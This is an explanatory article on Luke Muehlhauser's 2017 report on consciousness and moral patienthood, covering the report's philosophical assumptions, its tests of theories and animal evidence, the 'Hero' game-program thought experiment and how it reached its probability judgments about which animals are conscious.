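# Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood

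## The question the report asked and the assumptions it made

The *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* is a study of about 140,000 words on which kinds of beings matter morally for their own sake. Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published it in June 2017 and updated it in January 2018. He looked closely at only one ground for moral concern, conscious experience, and found no existing theory of consciousness convincing. He judged that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious, and that insects are unlikely to be.

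The question came out of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. The organization ranked causes partly by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, which requires deciding which individuals count. Muehlhauser announced the work on 6 June 2017 in *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, giving grants for chicken and fish welfare as examples of the spending it should inform. The inquiry had started at least a year earlier. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Chalmers* (2016) records a discussion of it in May 2016 with Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University.

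Muehlhauser said that he was not a specialist and that the report was long because it covered a wide range of material "with the shallowness of a non-expert". He spent more than 800 hours on it, including a lot of background reading, according to his answers in a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 June 2017. Chalmers was the only long-standing expert on consciousness to comment on a draft at length, and his view of what consciousness is was nearly the opposite of Muehlhauser's. Muehlhauser wanted to find out whether he could persuade himself, and did not expect to persuade career researchers of anything surprising. He therefore often states a position and points to the literature instead of arguing for it as a philosopher would.

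### Who might matter, and why consciousness came first

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. An adult human presumably qualifies and a rock does not. Muehlhauser also listed many harder cases, including bees, infants born without most of their brain, and a video-game character that ducks and cries out when shot. Calling a being a moral patient doesn't settle what anyone owes it. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that most people count many animals as moral patients but accept different moral constraints on how animals and humans are treated.

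Philosophers have proposed many criteria for moral patienthood. Some use consciousness itself, and others use valenced experience, which is conscious experience that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. More demanding accounts require rational agency, self-awareness, desires about the future or the ability to maintain reciprocal relationships. A variant requires only the potential for these, so a human fetus would qualify. Less demanding accounts require only learning, memory, selective attention or nociception, the nervous system's processing of actual or threatened bodily damage. On other accounts, being human or simply being alive is enough.

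Muehlhauser began with consciousness because he thought it was perhaps the most widely endorsed criterion for moral patienthood, and the one he felt surest of in his own case. It is also especially popular among consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes and whose theories suit a funder trying to do as much good as possible. In the question session, he added that theories that seem to leave out consciousness often turn out to include it. For instance, one theory used self-awareness as its criterion, but its notion of self-awareness presupposed consciousness. These are good reasons to start with consciousness, but they don't show that the other criteria are wrong, and he didn't claim they did.

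Muehlhauser doubted that being conscious would be enough to make something a moral patient. The philosopher Peter Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb, who sees and hears as other people do but feels nothing when his desires are satisfied or frustrated. Phenumb can still say which of his goals are important to him, and Carruthers found it obvious that he deserves sympathy when one of them fails. Muehlhauser at first agreed, but on reflection he leaned the other way, provided that Phenumb has no valenced experience at all. He compared Phenumb to people with auto-activation deficit, a neurological condition in which patients report almost no feeling or motivation. He imagined one such patient, Joan, playing chess. She can explain why losing her queen hurts her chances, but the loss does not bother her, and Muehlhauser's intuition was that nothing bad has happened to her. On this view, answering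 what he called the distribution question (which kinds of beings and systems are conscious) would not settle who is a moral patient. He said very little about valence and left it for later.

He also put off moral weight, meaning how much one moral patient's interests count compared with another's. Suppose the same money could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. A funder who knew that all of them were moral patients still wouldn't know which to help. Muehlhauser conceded that weights probably matter more to such a calculation than probabilities of moral patienthood do. For the animals at issue, he thought it very hard to defend a probability much below 1% or much above 99%, whereas weights might differ by orders of magnitude.

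### Consciousness defined by example

The word "consciousness" can mean being awake, responding to one's surroundings or being aware of oneself. Muehlhauser used it only for phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, or there being "something it is like" to be a given being. To avoid building a theory into the definition, he borrowed the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's method of defining consciousness by example. Positive examples include sensations, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. Negative examples include the release of growth hormone, knowledge that a person has but is not thinking about, and the nervous system's reaction to images masked so that the viewer never notices them. Consciousness is then defined as the most obvious feature, in terms of everyday psychology, that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

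Muehlhauser gave an example from playing basketball as a teenager. He would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing the ball and notice only about five seconds later, when the play ended and pain flooded in. The pain is a positive example of conscious experience. His nervous system's response to the injury before then is, as far as he knew, a negative example, although he suspected that a video would have shown him already favouring the ankle. An animal that limps or guards a wound might likewise do so without feeling pain.

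Muehlhauser acknowledged that some process in his brain may have been conscious of the injury before "he" was, and that future science could reclassify those five seconds as conscious. He therefore required only that the least contested negative examples plausibly lack consciousness. He also declined to define consciousness as whatever mental processes he happens to care about, since that would mix a scientific question with a moral one. He noted that Antonie van Leeuwenhoek studied microbes without first working out what people meant by "life". The comparison is fair, but every clear positive example here comes from humans who can say what they felt. The definition identifies what is being studied but doesn't provide a way to test whether a trout is conscious.

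### Four assumptions

Muehlhauser took the four assumptions that follow as premises and did not argue for them. The report's later survey of animals and brains does not test them.

Muehlhauser assumed physicalism, the view that physical processes will fully explain consciousness. He also assumed functionalism, which adds that the right kind of information processing is conscious whether it happens in neurons, silicon or anything else. He was quite confident of both. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers at leading departments, 56.5% accepted or leaned toward physicalism about the mind, and 27.1% rejected it or leaned against it. A functionalist can still deny that simple programs are conscious. Muehlhauser wrote a four-line program that forever increases a number labelled "my_pain" and prints it, and remarked that relabelling the number "my_pleasure" changes nothing of substance in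 what the computer does. He thought neither program feels anything. He expected the two assumptions to have little effect on his conclusions about which beings are conscious, except that they weaken some common arguments for panpsychism, the view that consciousness pervades nature.

Illusionism is the view that some seemingly central features of consciousness are illusions. Muehlhauser introduced it with the example of the blind spot. Each eye has a patch without light receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, but people don't see a hole there. Vision scientists explain why the visual field seems continuous, not how it is continuous, because it isn't. Muehlhauser likewise thought that people are mistaken in their conviction that experiences have "intrinsic" qualities no account of the brain's workings could capture, and that what needs explaining is why they have that conviction.

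Muehlhauser still held that consciousness exists. He wrote that there is something it is like to be a human, that there probably isn't for a chess computer, and that the difference matters morally. He largely agreed with Keith Frankish, the philosopher whose papers he relied on most, but they used different wording. Frankish calls phenomenal consciousness an illusion because he defines it as possession of the suspect qualities, whereas Muehlhauser defined it by examples, which exist whatever their nature turns out to be. Both are "strong" illusionists, who doubt that anything further remains once science has explained why people judge their experiences to have such qualities. A "weak" illusionist explains away the privacy or indescribability of experience but keeps the feel itself as something further.

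A standard objection to illusionism, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces to Chalmers, is that seeming to be in pain is already an experience, so the illusion presupposes what illusionists deny. Illusionists answer that being under an illusion means making certain judgments and having certain reactions, which a functional account can explain. The two sides disagree about whether that answer leaves something out, which is the same dispute they began with, and neither has a neutral way to settle it.

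Muehlhauser was quite confident that illusionism is true, at least for humans, though he admitted that few theorists hold it. He was unsure whether it implied much about other species. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish* (2017) records Frankish telling him that illusionism rules out panpsychism but is compatible with many views about which creatures are conscious. In the question session, Muehlhauser said he had always found the general approach of Daniel Dennett, the best-known illusionist, quite plausible, and that reading Frankish had raised his confidence more than any particular work in neuroscience had.

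The last assumption, fuzziness, is that no sharp line divides conscious from non-conscious beings, or conscious from non-conscious processes within one being. Muehlhauser held it with moderate confidence and illustrated it with a fable in which one tribe holds water sacred and another holds life sacred. When chemists discover that water is H2O, the first tribe can carry on almost as before. When biologists discover that life is a loose bundle of processes such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, with viruses and spores as borderline cases, the second tribe splits over which bundles are sacred. Muehlhauser expected consciousness to turn out to be a loose bundle too. If so, asking for the probability that a fish is conscious is like asking whether any birds are wise, a comparison he took from Dennett. He reluctantly kept asking for such probabilities because he lacked a better vocabulary.

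### Objections to functionalism and physicalism

Muehlhauser thought the triviality objection was perhaps the most compelling objection to functionalism he had seen. The philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern among its countless moving molecules matches the program's formal structure. If matching is all it takes to run a program, then a wall also runs whatever program is supposed to be conscious, and functionalism can't distinguish things that have minds from things that don't. Muehlhauser pointed to a possible reply from computational complexity theory, suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. If translating the water's motions into chess moves takes as much computing as choosing the moves, then the translator is playing the game and the waterfall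 contributes nothing to it.

In the question session, Muehlhauser called the objection serious, said he had no preferred reply, and was not confident that a satisfying one would ever appear. This fits poorly with his "quite confident" functionalism. The objection also matters more to the distribution question than he allowed, because without some rule for which matches count, there is no definite answer to which systems run the right process.

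A participant in the session also asked why Muehlhauser wrote as though fruit flies either are or are not conscious. He leaned toward what Chalmers calls type-A physicalism, on which, roughly, "conscious" is a label people apply to certain physical processes. On this view there is no deeper fact about where the label applies, just as there is none about whether a rock is a table if someone eats lunch on it. Muehlhauser replied that he thought the same of mountains, and that people talk without trouble about the chance of finding a mountain near a given city. The participant accepted that talking this way is convenient, but answered that the choice of boundary matters much more for insects than for mountains, and that readers may mistake a judgment partly about how to use a word for an estimate of a hidden fact. This objection seems right, and it applies to every probability Muehlhauser later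 gave.

Another questioner raised the "China brain", a thought experiment in which the population of China acts out the functions of a single brain. Muehlhauser said the nation would be conscious, by definition, if the people really carried out the right function. But he thought that function was so intricate that a population performing it would no longer look anything like a population, so he distrusted the intuition that the nation could not be conscious.

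### Moral judgment as a forecast

Muehlhauser did not believe in objective moral facts. When he judged that a being is a moral patient, he was trying to forecast what he would value if he knew more and had longer to think. Philosophers call this an ideal advisor theory. In the most laborious version of the process, he imagined many copies of himself learning many facts, weighing many arguments and then advising him. He gave less weight to intuitions that seemed like errors, such as disgust at spiders, and tried to make forecasts he could check, such as what he would think in two months. He went through only a small part of this process for the judgments he published.

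He expected some convergence, though not agreement, if his readers did the same. A reader with other values can therefore reject his moral verdicts without making any mistake he could point to. He suggested that such readers draw their own conclusions from the evidence. This works for the facts about neurons and behaviour, but less well for his probabilities of consciousness, which he admitted his moral intuitions had no doubt affected too.

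In the sharpest exchange of the question session, a critic asked why a funder should care about one analyst's idealized preferences when anti-realism about ethics is no more widely accepted than realism. The critic also asked for an edition with only the empirical material. Muehlhauser answered that nobody can solve moral philosophy before giving money away, that ideal advisor theory was especially popular among the colleagues most engaged with such questions, and that Open Philanthropy's decisions on farm animals did not rest on his intuitions alone. He added that the theory might end in utilitarianism, an ethics of duties or nihilism. The critic replied that this made the problem worse, because Muehlhauser had gone from the foundations of ethics straight to verdicts about animals and skipped the moral theory that should connect them. Muehlhauser never supplied that theory. His defence was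 that a funder has to act on some unproved view and had better examine it. That justifies having a working assumption but gives little reason to choose this one.

### Why pain matters if illusionism is true

Some philosophers find illusionism morally alarming. Galen Strawson has argued that if it were true, nobody would ever have suffered. François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, gives a more careful version of this worry in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*. He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night in the worst pain conceivable, cannot move for an hour, and by morning has forgotten everything. This seems bad, and bad because of how it feels. But illusionists deny that pain has the kind of feel most people suppose. If only such feels could have value, then nothing has value. If such feels would have had value but other things have value too, then pain is probably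 less bad than people think. Kammerer prefers this second option. An illusionist can also deny that the feel would have mattered, but must then explain why nearly everyone believes it would.

Muehlhauser had touched on this in his ankle example, where he wrote that his sense that pain is bad never depended on the features illusionists reject. He compared the rush of pain with the five seconds before it and hoped that nothing like the rush, whatever it is, happens to fish. Kammerer quotes the passage as an attractive answer for some illusionists, but notes that Muehlhauser regards it as a report of one intuition, not as his settled judgment. Kammerer has doubts about the answer. Illusionists say that introspection systematically misdescribes inner states, so he asks why they should trust it about whether one of those states is bad.

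Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that illusionists and their opponents can point to the same pains, such as the one that follows a punch on the nose, and disagree only about their nature. Similarly, Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures. Frankish thinks pain is bad because it seizes attention, disrupts thought and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. People imagine Piotr's agony by recalling real pain and attaching a theory about it that contributes nothing to the agony.

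This answers Strawson well but helps less with the injured ankle, because attention and desire come in degrees, and a man who favours an injured foot before he feels it is already reacting to harm. Kammerer had recognised that if frustrated desire is what makes pain bad, unconscious pain may frustrate desires too, which would weaken the contrast between conscious and unconscious pain. Muehlhauser needed that contrast. He had a hunch that the processes that generate the illusions are themselves part of what matters, so that without them all pain might be like the first five seconds after the injury, before it is felt. This would preserve the contrast, but it would also count against the moral patienthood of any animal that lacks those processes, and he held the hunch loosely. He could also imagine a being with clearer insight into its own mind, and fewer illusions, whose experiences mattered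 more than a human's.

Kammerer has since gone further, arguing in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) that if the mind is wholly material, consciousness probably has no special moral significance, and that we should stop basing ethics on it. The philosopher Leonard Dung defended the usual view, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024). Muehlhauser expected physicalism to make little difference to his conclusions, but if Kammerer is right, it undercuts his reason for asking about consciousness at all.

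## How the report tested theories, behaviour and brain anatomy as evidence

Muehlhauser found three common ways of arguing about which beings are conscious. Some writers assume a theory of consciousness and work out what it implies for a given animal. Others list features that seem to go with consciousness and check how many the animal has. Still others look for one feature that consciousness requires, such as a cortex, or one that guarantees it. He tried all three approaches, and none gave him an answer he trusted.

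### Applying a theory

Muehlhauser read about several functionalist theories and thought the science too immature to show whether any of them was promising. He reasoned that if most researchers shared the optimism of the best-known theorists, the number of theories should have shrunk over the previous two decades. He had the impression that theories kept multiplying, though he had not counted them. He found theories of how consciousness evolved no more convincing than theories of how it works.

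Muehlhauser used the philosopher Michael Tye's PANIC theory to show what was missing. On this theory, a mental state is conscious if it has Poised, Abstract, Nonconceptual, Intentional Content. Intentional content is information about something. This information must be poised to affect beliefs and desires, concern general properties rather than particular objects, and be finer-grained than the person's concepts, as when someone can tell two very similar reds apart without having a concept for each. Tye applied the theory to blindsight, in which people with brain damage deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but correctly guess whether an X or an O is there. He argued that the information guides their guesses but isn't poised to affect their beliefs, since they don't believe their own guesses. Muehlhauser asked what "belief" means here, and why such guesses don't count as beliefs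 when other weakly held impressions presumably do.

Muehlhauser thought a successful theory of consciousness should predict, fairly precisely, the details of what people report about their experience in everyday life, in experiments and after brain damage. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano had compared existing theories to a boy's explanation of a magic trick, that the magician makes it happen. Muehlhauser turned this complaint into a test. Specialists in programming, machine learning and robotics who heard a theory explained should be able to see, at least roughly, how to spend the next several years building a robot that works that way. One should also expect the robot to be conscious, and its consciousness to be the reason it reports being conscious. The last condition rules out a robot that merely plays a recording of such a report.

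Global workspace theory does well on part of this test. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed it into an account of the brain. It assumes that much of the mind consists of specialised modules working in isolation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines with differently angled ends look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, like a message board, where memory, planning and other systems can use it. In Dehaene's version, neurons in many brain areas exchange signals until they settle, for a few tenths of a second, on one interpretation of the scene.

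Engineers can build much of this, and Baars, Stan Franklin and others have implemented the theory in a software architecture called LIDA. Muehlhauser objected that the theory doesn't explain why pooling information would make people insist that they are conscious of some things and not others, or why they feel that no physical account could capture their experience. A robot with a message board could use what its camera picks up flexibly but would have no obvious reason to claim that there is something it is like to see.

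He had a similar complaint about integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a measure of how far a system's information is integrated. Integration falls under anaesthesia, but Graziano pointed out that most other brain functions decline too, including unconscious ones that depend on integration. People also can't report much of what their brains do, such as regulating blood flow, so the presence of integrated information doesn't explain how anyone comes to report an experience. Muehlhauser had not read the main papers on either theory in full and said his criticisms might be misguided.

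He did not conclude that these theories were false. He thought human consciousness might well depend on integrated information, a global workspace and representations of the brain's own states. Graziano's attention schema theory holds that people claim to be aware because the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. He thought it went slightly further than the rest, largely because it offers an illusionist explanation of why people are intuitively dualists. His standard therefore favours theories of the kind he already preferred. Someone who thinks that explaining reports leaves experience unexplained will find the standard too easy to meet, and will give a different answer about whether the robot is conscious.

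Muehlhauser's proposed research programme began with Graziano's theory and added ideas from three other people. Gary Drescher compared the qualities of experience to "gensyms", symbols that a program generates and can tell apart but can't analyse further, which might explain why people find those qualities impossible to describe. The philosopher David Armstrong discussed a stage illusion in which a black cloth hides a woman's head against a dark background, and the audience doesn't see a head and so thinks she has none. People might similarly fail to perceive that their experiences are brain processes and so conclude that the experiences are something else. Kammerer's work was meant to explain why illusionism is so hard to believe.

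Muehlhauser would first write toy programs that combined these ideas, then work with engineers on a program controlling an agent in a simple virtual world. The team would publish the code, invite critics to say which features of experience it failed to capture, and revise it. They would then use it to predict what people would report in new experiments. He expected that parts of the program, such as general-purpose learning, would have to remain unwritten, so the team would have to argue for its predictions instead of generating them by running the code. The plan is sensible, but it would take years, so it could not help a funder choosing between chickens and fish in 2017.

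Researchers have since tested rival theories more directly. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, compared global workspace theory and integrated information theory using predictions that advocates of each had agreed to in advance. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Some predictions of each theory held up and others failed, and the field still has no agreed theory. The predictions concerned where and when brain activity reflects what a person sees, so even a clear win for one theory would not have answered Muehlhauser's question about reports.

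### Arguing from similarity to humans

Muehlhauser could not observe his mother's consciousness, but he inferred it from her brain, behaviour, ancestry and the way she talks about experience, all of which are like his own. The same argument is weaker for a chimpanzee, weaker again for a pig, and weakest for a fish. The philosopher Gary Varner illustrated the danger of this reasoning with an argument that cattle probably hatch from eggs, because turkeys do and both are warm-blooded animals that people eat. Listing more shared features would not improve the argument. People can tell that it fails because they know how birds and mammals reproduce, but nobody has comparable knowledge about consciousness.

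Jason Schukraft, in an essay for the research group Rethink Priorities, raises a different difficulty, which is that each person is generalising from a single case, their own. He prefers inference to the best explanation. If an animal behaves enough like a human in pain, and no evidence suggests otherwise, then pain is the simplest explanation. This avoids generalising from one case but leaves open how much similarity is enough. Insects can't grimace because their exoskeletons are rigid, so the lack of a grimace is no evidence that they feel nothing. Schukraft concludes that no set of features works as a test for every kind of animal.

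Muehlhauser responded by collecting as many potentially consciousness-indicating features (PCIFs) as he could and letting readers discard those they thought irrelevant. His table has about 40 rows, ranging from brain mass and wound-guarding to grief and tool use. Its columns cover humans, chimpanzees, cows, chickens, rainbow trout, gazami crabs, fruit flies and the bacterium *E. coli*. He made the table broad because a short list is easy to rig, and he showed how a few well-chosen rows could make fish look very much like people. But he did not have time to fill most of the cells. Several rows have a single entry, and the row for teaching others has none. No specialist checked the values, and many came from one study that Muehlhauser had not read carefully.

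One row covers nociceptive reflexes, meaning movement away from something harmful, which both humans and rainbow trout have. Another column records whether humans sometimes perform each function without awareness, as they do with these reflexes. For example, a person's hand can pull back from a hot surface before the person feels any pain. The reflex therefore shows that a trout's nervous system detects harm and responds to it, but not whether the trout feels anything.

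More elaborate behaviour has the same problem. Muehlhauser quoted the neurologist Antonio Damasio's description of a man who froze in mid-conversation during an epileptic seizure, then picked up a cup, drank from it, stood and walked to the door without responding to his name. When he came round, he looked perplexed and asked, "What?" If a man can do all this without being conscious, a fish might also swim and feed without ever being conscious.

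The table's last column covers the enteric nervous system, the network of nerves in the human gut. Muehlhauser put its neuron count at about 400 million, compared with about 221 million in a chicken's brain, and thought it probably has nociceptors (receptors that detect damage). Few people think their gut is conscious. Slime moulds have no neurons but can store memories and solve mazes, and short computer programs also have many of the features usually taken as evidence of consciousness. These examples weaken that evidence only if the gut, the slime mould and the program lack consciousness. He took this to be the usual view and did not try to prove it.

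Muehlhauser also worried that different animals can do the same thing by different means, just as programmers can sort a list with different algorithms, so a behaviour that involves consciousness in one species may not in another. He doubted many of the studies of animal behaviour, too. When researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments, 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals, and he suspected that animal research would also fare badly.

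Reporting the details of conscious experience to scientists was the only feature in the table that was present in humans and marked absent everywhere else. Muehlhauser considered human self-report the best evidence available. He knew about consciousness from his own case, and other people's descriptions let researchers match particular experiences to particular brain processes. Such descriptions are also the only way to discover that a behaviour sometimes happens without awareness, as with blindsight. He recognised that some fields avoid self-report because it is unreliable, and that animals may be conscious without being able to describe it. He thought the best hope of learning whether trout are conscious was to learn much more about consciousness in people, but studies of people had not yet identified any feature that he could confidently look for in a trout.

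### Whether consciousness requires a cortex

A feature necessary for consciousness would at least rule out the animals that lack it. Muehlhauser examined only one candidate in detail, the cortex, which is the outer layer of the brain's hemispheres. Some versions of the view that consciousness requires a cortex specify the neocortex, which mammals have but birds and fishes, on the usual definition, do not. If those versions are right, chickens and trout are not conscious, and a funder does not need to worry about their welfare.

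The case for the view rests on two kinds of evidence from humans. People seem to be aware of what certain cortical regions are doing but not of activity elsewhere, and consciousness seems to disappear when damage or disruption stops those regions working and to return when they recover. James Rose, a proponent whom Muehlhauser interviewed, said the argument depends on many lines of research that support the same conclusion. Muehlhauser had time to look closely at only one, vision.

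Muehlhauser described a leading but disputed theory, taken mainly from the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, that the human brain processes vision in two largely separate streams. In this theory, the ventral stream identifies objects and usually leads to conscious sight, while the dorsal stream guides movements towards objects and is not part of conscious experience. Goodale and Milner compare this to a human operator choosing a rock for a robot on Mars, which then works out for itself how to reach and grasp it.

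Simpler animals also have separate visual systems for different tasks. In the 1970s David Ingle removed the optic tectum from one side of frogs' brains, and the cut nerves grew back to the other side. The frogs then snapped at prey in the mirror-image direction but still jumped around barriers normally. According to Goodale and Milner, the question of what such a frog "sees" has no sensible answer, because no single picture of the world controls its behaviour.

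This research shows that sophisticated vision can occur without awareness, but it gives little support to the claim that consciousness needs a cortex. Both human visual streams run through the cortex, so the research only compares different parts of it. Muehlhauser thought the theory "not very suggestive" on its own and said it would matter if pain, emotion and memory followed the same pattern, but he did not check whether they do. Reduced cortical activity in patients in a vegetative state also offers some support for the claim, as does one hypothesis about how anaesthetics work, but he did not assess that research closely either.

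Much of the opposing case comes from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres would be. These children smile, laugh, cry, and prefer particular toys, tunes and people. In a later survey of 108 main caregivers of children with the condition, 94% said their child could feel pain, and 88% said the child took turns with them during play.

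Muehlhauser gave three reasons why these children do not refute the cortex-required view. The children can't describe any experiences they may have. Most retain small pieces of cortex, which might be enough for consciousness. And a brain that develops without most of its cortex may use other regions to do what the cortex normally does. The survey also records the beliefs of devoted caregivers, who are judging from the same kind of behaviour whose meaning is in dispute.

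He also described Mike, a Colorado chicken who lived for 18 months after his owner cut off most of his head in 1945, leaving one ear and most of the brain stem. Mike still tried to preen and crow. People who think consciousness requires a cortex can take this as proof of how much an unconscious body can do, while their opponents can see it as evidence that a brain stem is enough for consciousness.

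Even if humans need a cortex to be conscious, other animals might not. Some researchers think that functions essential to consciousness moved from older brain structures to the cortex as mammals evolved. If so, a fish could be conscious using the older structures. Schukraft likewise notes that cells outside a neocortex may serve the same function in other species. Muehlhauser judged the case for requiring a cortex weak or at least equivocal, though he could imagine further research strengthening it. Given how little of the evidence he had checked, his judgment is a reason not to exclude birds and fishes, but it is not evidence that they are conscious.

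### The Hero exercise

Muehlhauser thought words such as "goal", "belief" and "self-model" let theorists avoid saying what they mean, and that computer code would force them to be precise. He used *MESH: Hero* as his example, a puzzle game for which he had once written some extra objects. The player guides a character called Hero across a grid of tiles to an exit. If a bomb goes off nearby and Hero has no shield, the program removes Hero and puts a picture of a grave on the tile. An enemy called the Worm moves one tile closer to Hero each turn, so it looks as though it wants to catch him. Muehlhauser thought that neither Hero nor the Worm mattered morally.

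He then imagined a series of improvements to Hero. In the first version, Hero plans his route by searching through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does. In the next, he can detect only what is in his line of sight, so he has to explore and build up knowledge of the level as he goes. Then his movement becomes smooth, and he gets a "skin", a layer of pixels that checks for contact every millisecond. One in a hundred of these pixels becomes a nociceptor, and contact there makes Hero move away. Hero then gets a health meter that starts at 1,000 and loses one point for contact with the skin and five for contact deeper inside. He dies when it reaches zero. Finally, he gets a "brain", a block of 50 by 50 pixels in his head. The nociceptors now send signals to the brain, which triggers the movement away.

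By this stage Hero arguably meets several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used to argue that fishes are conscious. He has nociceptors, a brain that processes their signals, representations of his surroundings and, in the health meter, a crude model of himself. Muehlhauser still thought that Hero was not conscious and guessed that Braithwaite would agree. He acknowledged that the exercise doesn't refute her account, because Hero does not fit every detail of it. But it gives her, and anyone with a similar list, reason to specify what a program would need in order to have a "mental representation" in the relevant sense. Philosophers who base moral status on rational agency have similar reason to specify what they mean by it, since Hero already works out how to achieve a goal.

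When he continued the exercise in his head, he began to worry about two kinds of program. One was a program too complicated for him to follow, such as a large neural network that had learned the game from raw pixels over millions of attempts, especially if its behaviour was highly sophisticated. The other was a program he could follow that seemed to capture most details of his own experience. He had a rough mental sketch of such a program, based on the ideas from Graziano, Drescher, Armstrong and Kammerer, but gave it little weight and did not describe it in detail.

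His intuitions about Hero are doubtful evidence that simple programs lack consciousness. Schukraft describes a "common ground problem" in which theorists start with very different ideas of how widespread consciousness is, so a conclusion that one of them finds absurd may not trouble another. For example, one of Muehlhauser's own interviews, Open Philanthropy's *Brian Tomasik, Research Lead, Foundational Research Institute* (2016), covers Tomasik's version of panpsychism. A panpsychist could look at the same code and conclude that Hero has a faint trace of experience, and nothing in the exercise would show that this is wrong.

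Muehlhauser's assumptions also make the intuitions less informative. As a functionalist, he believed that some program would be conscious, and anyone who traced that program line by line would find only ordinary operations, as they do with Hero. Following a program's code therefore can't show that the program isn't conscious. And if there is no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, one shouldn't expect any single addition to a program to change one's judgment, even if the series of additions ends with a conscious being. His judgment that Hero feels nothing may well be right, but it mostly restates the view he started with.

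## The probabilities for animals and AlphaGo, and how they were reached

Muehlhauser had no theory of consciousness he trusted, no feature he could confidently treat as a sign of it, and no good reason to think it requires a cortex. His estimates therefore depended heavily on four broad considerations and the weight he gave each.

### Four broad considerations

Consciousness inessentialism is the view that a system could in principle produce any intelligent behaviour without being conscious. The philosopher Owen Flanagan named the view in 1992 and rejected it, but Muehlhauser found it plausible. Engineers had built machines that played Go and translated between languages without first working out what consciousness is, even though people may need consciousness to do both.

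His main example was a giant lookup table. A program can multiply two numbers between 1 and 100 by calculating the answer, or it can store all 10,000 answers and look up the right one. In principle, a table could replace a human brain by listing how the body responds to every possible sensory input. Such a table would not fit inside the observable universe. Even a table of all twenty-remark conversations, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. If the brain table could exist, it would produce everything a person does, including writing articles about consciousness, but Muehlhauser held that it would not be conscious.

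He gave a second example that is closer to a brain. Suppose consciousness requires one part of the brain to pass information to another in its ordinary form. Suppose also that the brain is rewired so that the first part encrypts the information and the second part processes it without decrypting it, using a technique called fully homomorphic encryption. A third part decrypts the result and turns it into speech. The person would describe the same experiences as before but, if the first supposition is true, would have none.

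These examples show at most that clever behaviour could occur without consciousness, not that it does in any animal. Muehlhauser accepted this. He thought it reasonable to start by assuming that mammals are conscious, because they share fairly recent ancestors with humans and have similar brains. He took inessentialism to mean only that clever behaviour isn't enough to establish consciousness, which makes it easier to believe that consciousness is rare.

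The probabilities also depend on how complex consciousness is. The more parts it needs, and the more precisely they must fit together, the fewer systems should have it, just as fewer computers run Windows than run an operating system of any kind. Under panpsychism, consciousness is as simple and widespread as possible. First-order theories, such as Tye's PANIC theory, require information that is available to guide thought or action. Tye concluded that some insects are conscious, and Muehlhauser suspected that the theory also implies that some webcams are. Higher-order theories also require the brain to represent its own processing, for instance as something it is attending to, so they usually imply that fewer animals are conscious.

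Muehlhauser leaned towards higher-order theories, because blindsight and the dorsal visual stream seem to meet first-order conditions without producing awareness. He also thought that early scientific progress tends to make models of a phenomenon more complicated. For example, recognising oneself in a mirror takes a great deal of computation, though it feels like a single step, and gorillas generally fail at it while chimpanzees seem to succeed. In an appendix to the report, he admitted that he was no historian of science and that life is a partial counterexample, because biologists found it to be more complicated than people had supposed but also more widespread.

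The steady discovery of sophisticated behaviour in more species is the consideration that most favours widespread consciousness. Researchers have reported assassin bugs using captured termites as bait, fish inferring their social rank, and scrub-jays planning for future days. Muehlhauser distrusted many such studies but thought the trend was real, partly because even sceptics accept much of the evidence. Clive Wynne, a psychologist who avoids speaking of animal "thought", accepts that meerkats teach one another, that pigeons can tell Monet's school of painting from Picasso's, and that a dog called Chaser learned more than 1,000 words. Muehlhauser expected the trend to survive even if 60% of the findings Wynne accepts failed to replicate. But the trend offers little evidence of consciousness to someone who accepts inessentialism and thinks such behaviour can easily occur without consciousness.

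Finally, people readily attribute human feelings to animals, robots and even moving shapes. The microbiologist H.S. Jennings thought that if amoebas were as large as dogs, people would assume they were conscious too. In an example Muehlhauser took from Dennett, experimenters put a patch over a rabbit's left eye and teach it to fear something. When they move the patch to the right eye, the rabbit is no longer afraid of the same thing. Muehlhauser concluded that being a rabbit is probably not like being a human who can't reason very well. He thought correcting for anthropomorphism should make most people think consciousness is rarer than they did before.

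The rabbit example is good evidence that a rabbit's experience would be unlike a human's, but weak evidence that a rabbit has no experience at all. *Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that people are too sceptical about animal sentience, so it is unclear whether a typical reader should become more or less sceptical.

Muehlhauser judged that three of the four considerations favour the view that consciousness is rare, yet he gave every vertebrate he rated a probability above 50%. He did not say how far each consideration should move an estimate, so readers cannot derive his probabilities from the considerations.

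### Intuitions first, factors afterwards

Muehlhauser produced the probabilities by intuition. He then identified four factors that seemed to be influencing them: how long ago an animal's ancestors split from those of humans, how similar its brain is to a human brain, how sophisticated its behaviour appears, and how many neurons it has. He had no formula for combining them. After putting the factors in a table, he thought further about how much such weak evidence should count and slightly changed some of the probabilities.

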